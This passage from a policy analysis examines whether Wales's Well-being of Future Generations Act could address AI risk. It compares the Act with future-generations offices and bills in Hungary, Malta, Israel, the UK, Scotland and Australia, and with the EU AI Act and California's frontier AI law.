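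But the Commissioner's office can borrow expertise more easily on climate than it could on AI. The UK Government has a legal duty to assess climate risks every five years, and its independent advisers have published a summary for Wales. The environmental regulator employs scientists, and its chair sits on the Commissioner's panel. Nelson and her colleagues also know climate well enough to judge whether a study is sound.

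The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which began with the Bletchley Park summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries. A second edition came out in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and its main dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Commissioner could cite it much as he cites climate assessments, and it would then be unfair to accuse him of relying on science fiction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also publishes assessments of how AI is changing cyberattacks.

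These sources are good enough for advice on preparing for misuse. Neither is specifically about Wales, but Welsh and English hospitals use similar computers, so the lack of Welsh evidence matters less than it would for flooding. The Commissioner could quote their findings and ask every public services board to plan for an AI-assisted attack, as he asked them to plan for climate risks. This would require knowledge of public services and emergency planning, which his office has, and very little knowledge of how models work.

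The international report is less help with loss of control. The experts who contributed to it disagree about how likely that is, and the report describes their disagreement without settling it. Climate science has disputes too, such as when ice sheets might collapse, but it has agreed figures for much of what a council needs to plan for. The Commissioner would have to decide how seriously to take loss of control, which some specialists consider a remote danger. As a guardian of future generations, he could reasonably say that a disputed risk of permanent catastrophe deserves attention, but he would find it much harder to say which safeguards would be adequate.

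Published reviews also go out of date quickly, since developers may release several important models between editions. A general review cannot show whether a particular company's tests were any good. If a developer called its model safe and an outside evaluator disagreed, the Commissioner could report the dispute but could not judge who was right. Most ministers and judges would be in the same position, and they rely on advisers they trust.

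Wales has some people who could advise the Commissioner. In October 2021 his office took part in an online workshop with the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, and one topic was the place of technology in the Act (the agenda is in *Workshop Summary*). The Learned Society of Wales (2025), the national academy, has published a briefing on AI that gives cancer diagnosis and ocean modelling as examples of Welsh success and lists the public's concerns as jobs, disinformation, intellectual property, the digital divide and privacy. This knowledge is valuable, but it is mostly about how organisations use AI and what happens to people's data. The Welsh Government's expert AI group also focuses on public services (Gregory, 2025, *Wales launches expert AI group to shape future of public services*). People who test frontier models mostly work elsewhere, though many of them would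 probably agree to advise a statutory commissioner.

To use outside expertise well, the office needs at least one person who follows the field closely enough to choose its sources and notice when they are out of date. At the office's median salary, with pension and national insurance added, that person would cost roughly £60,000 a year, or nearly 4% of its spending. This is a lot for the office when ministers still decide its funding one year at a time. A secondment from a university or a government department might be cheaper, but the office had no paid secondees in 2024-25 or the year before.

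The office could also use outside money to pay for an AI post. Walker told the committee that the office had raised £2.9 million over nine years on top of its core funding, mainly through sponsorship of the leadership programme. A university or charitable foundation could sponsor the post. An AI company would be a poor choice of sponsor, since the Commissioner might need to criticise it.

In its annual report for 2024-25, the office said its plan on AI for the following year was to begin writing principles for how its own staff use it. Walker has since made AI a critical focus, and he told the committee that he would review his strategy around the end of 2026. He could use that review to decide whether to dedicate a member of staff to AI.

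## Would a differently worded law reach further?

The Welsh Act has no goal that names dangerous technology, and its Commissioner can review only Welsh public bodies. Other legislatures have chosen differently on one or both points, and their experience helps to show whether new wording would bring the Act closer to covering AI risk. This matters now because Plaid Cymru, which leads the Welsh Government, has promised to review the Act.

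### Environmental guardians in Hungary and Malta

Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to the post in 2008. His job was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and he had strong powers within that subject. He could investigate complaints from the public and call on private companies as well as authorities to stop unlawful damage to the environment.

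The post lasted less than four years in that form. In 2012 Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office, and the guardian of future generations became a deputy who often has to persuade the chief ombudsman to act. The deputy looks after the heritage that Hungary's new constitution protects for future generations, such as farmland, forests, water and native species.

That constitution does name one technology, because it commits the state to farming without genetically modified organisms. But the wording confirmed an existing policy, since Hungary had banned growing a genetically modified maize in 2005, six years before parliament adopted the constitution.

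Malta's *Sustainable Development Act* of 2012 set up a Guardian of Future Generations to promote sustainable development within and between generations. The Guardian can advise the government and encourage companies, but cannot compel either. The office is best known for objecting to overdevelopment. Malta took up AI through other institutions, with a digital innovation authority in 2018 and a national AI strategy in 2019.

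### Technology on Israel's list

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its own Commission for Future Generations under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. The law listed about a dozen fields in which a bill might affect future generations, including natural resources, health, demography, science and technology. It excluded defence and foreign affairs, so today it would leave out military AI and much state-sponsored hacking.

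Shoham could demand information from ministries, give Knesset committees his opinion on a bill, and ask for time to prepare that opinion, which might delay the bill. Listing technology does not seem to have made it a priority, since his best-known work was on the environment, health and education. This is weak evidence about AI, because the commission stopped work in 2006, when hardly any politicians were thinking about AI risk. Still, an office with a dozen subjects has to choose among them, and a subject's presence on the list gives the office little reason to choose it over the others.

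The Knesset did not replace Shoham when his term ended, and later repealed the law. *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019), a paper for a cross-party group of UK parliamentarians, cites analysis suggesting that the commission's legitimacy depended too much on Shoham himself. It also warns that offices with veto powers have not lasted long, and concludes that a UK commissioner should have little more power than the Welsh one, or perhaps less.

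That warning is based on few cases. Hungary reorganised all its specialist ombudsmen at once, including the one for data protection, so Fülöp's powers may not explain what happened to his post. The warning is more persuasive as a point about politics, since a government can easily abolish an obstructive office that has few supporters.

### Existential risk in Lord Bird's Bill

The 2019 paper addressed technology much more directly than any of these laws. It listed AI and synthetic biology among the sources of human-made risk. It called existential risk from new technology a "blind spot" in earlier bodies for future generations, and recommended giving a UK office an explicit mandate to consider that risk. It also proposed making a cabinet minister responsible for assessing national risks at least 25 years ahead. At the time, the UK Government's assessment covered only the next two years.

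John Bird, founder of the Big Issue magazine and an independent member of the House of Lords, used the paper to draft a private member's bill, which a member introduces without government backing. In an article for PoliticsHome, he shared the paper's concern about technology, listing runaway technological "advancements" among existential risks, along with global warming, poverty and pandemics.

He introduced several versions of the Bill, and none of their long titles, which summarise what a bill is for, mentions catastrophic or existential risk. The closest provision in the 2022 version, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, is clause 16, which would have required a minister to publish a "futures and forecasting report" within a year of each general election. The minister would have had to assess risks for at least the next 25 years, including "high-impact, low-probability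 risks", global risks and risks that might emerge later. The report would also have included each department's plans for preventing or preparing for those risks.

Clause 16 does not use the word "existential". Bird (2022), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, wrote that the forecasting report was meant to improve the UK's preparedness for existential risk, but the notes are not part of the Bill.

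The missing word would probably not have mattered. Loss of control over AI is a global risk that may grow, and many specialists consider it improbable but extremely damaging, so it fits clause 16 on several grounds. It fits section 11 of the Welsh Act far less well, because that section requires ministers to predict "likely" trends. Bird did keep some of the Welsh law's environmental slant. The minister had to take into account advice from two expert bodies on climate change and one on biodiversity, but none on technology.

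If Parliament had passed the Bill in 2022, the general election of July 2024 would have given a minister until July 2025 to publish the forecasting report. AI would have been hard to leave out, since the UK had hosted the Bletchley Park summit less than a year before the election. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for the AI Security Institute, would then have had to publish its plans for dealing with AI risk. It would also have had its own well-being objectives, and a new Future Generations Commission could have reviewed whether it was meeting them.

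If the department had ignored the Commission's recommendations, the Commission could have investigated after six months and then gone to the High Court. Any member of the public could have brought a case too, and the court could have imposed a fine. These powers are much stronger than the Welsh Commissioner's. But Bird copied the exceptions in section 22 of the Welsh Act, so a department could still have lawfully rejected a recommendation. The Bill also exempted Parliament, so no court could have ordered it to pass a law on frontier AI. The minister could have left out of the report anything that would harm national security if published, which might have included the most worrying test results.

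The Bill would have bound the department that tests frontier models and advises on laws for them, so it would have come much closer to AI developers than the Welsh Act does. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2019-21*, the long title of an earlier version included a requirement for companies to consider the impact of their activities on the UK's well-being. A duty to consider would have been weak, but it would have applied to AI developers directly. The long title of the 2022 version has no such requirement.

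None of the versions became law. The House of Lords gave the 2021-22 version its third reading on 4 February 2022, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). It reached the House of Commons, where the Conservative MP Simon Fell sponsored it, but went no further. Bird introduced another Bill that July, which also lapsed.

The UK Government has since done part of what Bird wanted, without passing a law. Its 2023 National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over time. A government can therefore take up AI risk without a future generations law, although it can also drop it more easily.

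### Scotland, Australia, the UN and the EU

In March 2025 the Labour politician Sarah Boyack introduced a bill in the Scottish Parliament that would have created a future generations commissioner and given public bodies duties on well-being and sustainable development. It had not become law when the parliamentary term ended in 2026. Cost was one obstacle, because Scotland already had several commissioners and a parliamentary committee had recommended against creating more that would mainly act as advocates.

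Sophie Scamps, an independent member of the Australian Parliament, introduced a *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* in February 2025. It would have created a commissioner and obliged the government to consider future generations when making decisions. The Bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the May election. Boyack and Scamps both based their bills on well-being and fairness between generations rather than on technological risk.

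Governments at the UN agreed on the *Declaration on Future Generations* in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They committed to using the benefits of new and emerging technologies and reducing the risks through effective governance. This commitment is broad enough to include AI risk, but the declaration is not binding and gives nobody the power to check whether governments keep it.

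The detailed commitments on AI are in another annex, the Global Digital Compact. In it, governments agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it, and the General Assembly established both in 2025. The panel covers only civilian AI. The UN's practical work on AI thus came from an agreement on digital technology rather than from the declaration, which governments adopted on the same day.

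The EU has made a similar division. Since December 2024 it has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. The Good Lobby (2026), a European campaign group, says intergenerational fairness is rising up the EU's agenda. The letter setting out Micallef's duties mentions AI mainly for its effect on the cultural and creative industries. Other commissioners handle the EU's law on AI.

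### Laws written for AI companies

The EU's *AI Act* of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

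California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025. It covers catastrophic risks, including the risk of an incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Its listed causes of catastrophe include a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks.

It is too early to say how much safer either law has made AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice on these rules, while Meta refused, but the companies that signed had already published safety policies. Both laws still impose binding duties on developers, which no future generations law has done.

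| Law or text | Main wording | Powers | Content on AI or technology | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman | Right to a healthy environment | Could pursue authorities and private polluters until 2012; weaker since | Constitution commits to farming without genetically modified organisms | Continues as a deputy post |
| Malta's Guardian | Sustainable development | Advice and advocacy | No specific provision known | Created in 2012 |
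| Israel's commission | About a dozen policy fields | Information, opinions on bills, delay | Lists science and technology | Stopped in 2006; law later repealed |
| Lord Bird's Bill (2022 version) | Brundtland formula | Reviews, investigations, court action | 25-year assessment of emerging and extreme risks | Lapsed |
| Scottish bill (2025) | Well-being and sustainable development | Duties on public bodies; a commissioner | No specific provision known | Did not become law |
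| Australian bill (2025) | Well-being of future generations | Duty on government; a commissioner | No specific provision known | Lapsed |
| UN declaration (2024) | Needs and interests of future generations | None | New and emerging technologies in general | Adopted; not binding |
| EU work on intergenerational fairness | Fairness between generations | Policy coordination | AI in the cultural and creative industries | Policy programme |
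| EU AI Act (2024) | Systemic risk from general-purpose models | Duties on developers; fines | The law's whole subject | In force |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Duties on developers; penalties | The law's whole subject | Passed in 2025 |

### Whether the wording made a difference

Powers and jurisdiction seem to have mattered more than wording. Israel's law named technology, but the commission could act only on ministries and the Knesset, and it mostly worked on other subjects. Hungary's ombudsman could pursue private polluters for a few years because the law covered them, even though it did not name technology. Of these laws, only the EU's and California's name the danger and also bind the companies that might cause it.

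Wording still affects what an office spends its time on. Fülöp could not have used his powers against a company with an unsafe AI model unless it was also damaging the environment. A legislature that wants to reduce AI risk therefore needs a law that covers AI and gives the office power over developers. Without that power, the office may pay more attention to AI but still be unable to affect developers.

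Most of these laws are older than modern AI, which weakens the comparison. No country has yet given a guardian of future generations an explicit duty on existential risk and then let the office work for several years, so the 2019 paper's main recommendation is untested.

### The promised review

Plaid Cymru promised in its manifesto for the May 2026 election to review the Welsh Act and work with the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales so that the Act "delivers meaningful, measurable change". The Commissioner quoted the pledge back to the new ministers in his July briefing and told them he looked forward to working on it.

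The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee had already proposed in March that ministers carry out a rapid review, send draft findings to the Senedd by June 2027 and make any changes before the 2030 election. The previous government had commissioned preliminary work on a full evaluation, though Walker told the committee he would have expected to be much more closely involved.

None of the committee's eight recommendations mentions AI. The committee formally endorsed five of Walker's 50 recommendations, on subjects such as prevention, partnerships and the review itself, but not his request for a national commission on AI. The committee was trying to find out why a law with so much support had changed so little, and most of its witnesses focused on budgets, enforcement and paperwork.

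Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, has similar priorities. He wants new public bodies to come under the Act as soon as ministers create them. He has asked for a common framework for well-being objectives, because bodies now set them so differently that he finds it impossible to assess overall progress. He also wants public bodies to be required to send him their objectives, plans and annual reports. He wants ministers to protect money for prevention and simplify the partnerships that councils and health boards have to join. When the committee reported, he particularly welcomed its support for involving the public in what happens next.

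AI is not among these priorities. Some of them could help indirectly, since a common framework would make it easier to see how many public bodies had planned for a long loss of their computer systems. Walker and Peter Davies, the former Sustainable Futures Commissioner, have also called for a national conversation about Wales in 2100. People asked to think that far ahead may well bring up AI, though they would need good information to discuss more than jobs and chatbots.

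### A goal or an indicator on technology

The most visible change would be to add an eighth well-being goal, such as "A Wales protected from dangerous technology". Every public body would then have to set objectives designed to maximise its contribution to that goal. A health board could do something useful, but the national museum and the Arts Council could do very little, and would have to contrive a contribution or explain why theirs was so small.

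A better option would be to amend the resilience goal, which on its most natural reading covers only resilience that comes from nature. The Senedd could add that a resilient Wales is prepared for severe disruption "whatever its cause". This would settle the ambiguity and cover an AI-assisted attack on hospitals without mentioning a technology that may look very different in 20 years. Because the amendment is about preparing Welsh services, it would also be easier to keep within devolved powers than a goal about preventing companies from building dangerous models.

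An indicator would be easier to introduce, because ministers can set one without a new law, but its effect would probably be small. Wales already has 50 national indicators, and the Auditor General told the committee that public bodies do not have to take them into account when they monitor their own progress.

Changing the indicators also meets some resistance. Walker told the committee that frequent revisions would "keep moving the goalposts", and the committee agreed that this was not the time for a review. By July, however, he supported a review that would add the food indicator he wants. If ministers revise the list to add food, they could also add a measure of preparedness for computer failures with little extra work.

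### A wider trends report

Changing the Future Trends Report would probably achieve more for the effort. The Senedd could amend section 11 to require ministers to look at least 25 years ahead and assess serious risks, including improbable ones, as well as likely trends. It could also require them to consider the UK's national risk assessments and the main international assessment of AI, as they must already consider the UK's assessment of climate risk.

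Bird's Bill would also have required each public body to explain, in its published statement, how its well-being objectives took account of the forecasting report. Section 7 of the Welsh Act, which governs these statements, has no such requirement. If it did, a council that read about AI-assisted attacks in the trends report and did nothing would at least have to write down why. An auditor could check for that explanation without knowing anything about AI models.

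A change in the law would come too late for the next trends report, which ministers must publish by May 2027, a month before the committee's deadline for the review's draft findings. The first edition under the new rules would come after the 2030 election, possibly as late as 2031. But section 11 already allows ministers to include other material, so they could add a chapter on extreme risks to the coming edition and use the review to make such a chapter compulsory.

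### More public bodies

Adding bodies to the Act's list would do little about AI risk. The Welsh Government selects bodies based on their funding, their effect on well-being, their functions and whether the Auditor General can audit them. It excludes inspectorates, tribunals and advisory bodies because their functions are not the right kind. Walker wants broader criteria that would bring in Estyn, which inspects schools, and Planning and Environment Decisions Wales, which handles planning appeals.

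The planning body would be relevant to data centres because it also examines applications that ministers have called in, such as the one at Cardiff East. But ministers make the final decision in those cases, and the Act already binds them.

Adding private companies is more promising. According to its explanatory notes, Bird's Bill would have covered companies to the extent that they carried out public functions. A similar rule in Wales might bind a firm that runs outpatient appointments for a health board, but it would not bind the American developer whose AI model the firm uses, because selling software is not a public function.

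Adding UK departments to the law would make more difference than adding any other bodies, but the Senedd has very little scope to do so. It generally needs UK ministers' consent to impose duties on authorities that deal with reserved matters.

### Stronger duties

The committee's main proposal on enforcement is to let the Commissioner bring legal challenges against public bodies. Sophie Howe suggested a narrower power to go to court when a body did not comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. Neither would help against an AI developer, because both apply only to public bodies.

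A new power to obtain information would be more useful for AI. The Senedd could let the Commissioner demand documents from companies that supply public bodies, limited to those about the safety of the products they have sold. Some developers would refuse, and a Welsh order might not reach a foreign company. A purchasing rule that made disclosure a condition of sale would be more practical.

In its evidence, Audit Wales suggested a different change, moving responsibility for the Act's statutory guidance from ministers to the Commissioner. A Commissioner who wanted every health board to plan for an AI-assisted attack could then say so in guidance that the boards had a legal duty to consider. The Commissioner's office would first need to recruit or borrow some expertise.

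The committee also wants the next government to consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, with the new arrangements in place by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. That would make it easier for a Commissioner to criticise ministers' efforts to attract AI companies.

### Whether more breadth would weaken the Act

Many people who work with the Act already think it is too broad. Carnegie UK's *Future wellbeing policy* (2026), which draws on a workshop in Cardiff that January, says the Act's broad and sometimes abstract nature is a barrier to its success because people may not see how it applies to their daily decisions. According to the Caerphilly Observer, Mick Antoniw recalled that the law began as a sustainability bill, but nobody could define sustainability, and he thought "future generations" might be just as nebulous.

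Councils also complain about the workload. The Vale of Glamorgan told the committee that it spends nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing the local well-being assessment and plan. If AI gets its own goal, campaigners for food, housing and mental health will reasonably ask for their own, and each new goal will reduce the weight given to the others.

This is a strong objection to an eighth goal, but it hardly applies to the trends report. One team of officials would write the new material, and councils would have less research to do. The 2019 paper similarly suggested that the UK place duties on the parts of public bodies that set strategy and oversee risk instead of on every decision. A precise duty can also make a vague law clearer. It is easier to check whether ministers have assessed risks 25 years ahead than whether they have sought to avoid compromising the needs of future generations.

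Mentioning AI risk specifically might also help individual officials. Carnegie UK quotes a description of the Act as an "excuse for good people to do the right thing". An emergency planner who already worries about AI-assisted attacks may find it hard to justify spending time on them if neither the Act nor its guidance mentions them, and one sentence in the trends report could be enough to persuade a manager.

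### Whether Wales is the wrong level of government

California's law shows that a government below national level can regulate frontier AI. But several leading developers have their headquarters there, and a US state has wide powers over companies that operate in it. Wales has no frontier developer, and most of the relevant powers are reserved to Westminster. Wales is therefore the wrong level of government for testing and licensing models, and rewriting the Act would not change that.

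Preparing for the consequences is different, because Welsh bodies run the hospitals, councils and fire services that would have to respond. These bodies already have emergency planning duties under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a UK law, which limits what the Welsh Act can add. However, emergency planners work mainly on what might happen in the next few years, while a hospital may become dependent on one AI supplier through a contract or building plan that lasts much longer. The Welsh Act applies to these longer-term decisions, which emergency planning law mostly does not cover.

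Welsh wording can also spread. Bird's Bill repeats the Act's sustainable development principle almost word for word. Walker's office takes part in UN discussions on future generations and works with Micallef's team in Brussels. Foundations for Tomorrow, a youth-led Australian non-profit, told the Senedd committee that the Welsh model had created momentum around the world. If the Senedd added a duty to assess extreme risks, campaigners elsewhere might copy it into bills for national governments, which have more power over AI companies. So far, though, the bills in Westminster, Edinburgh and Canberra have all failed.
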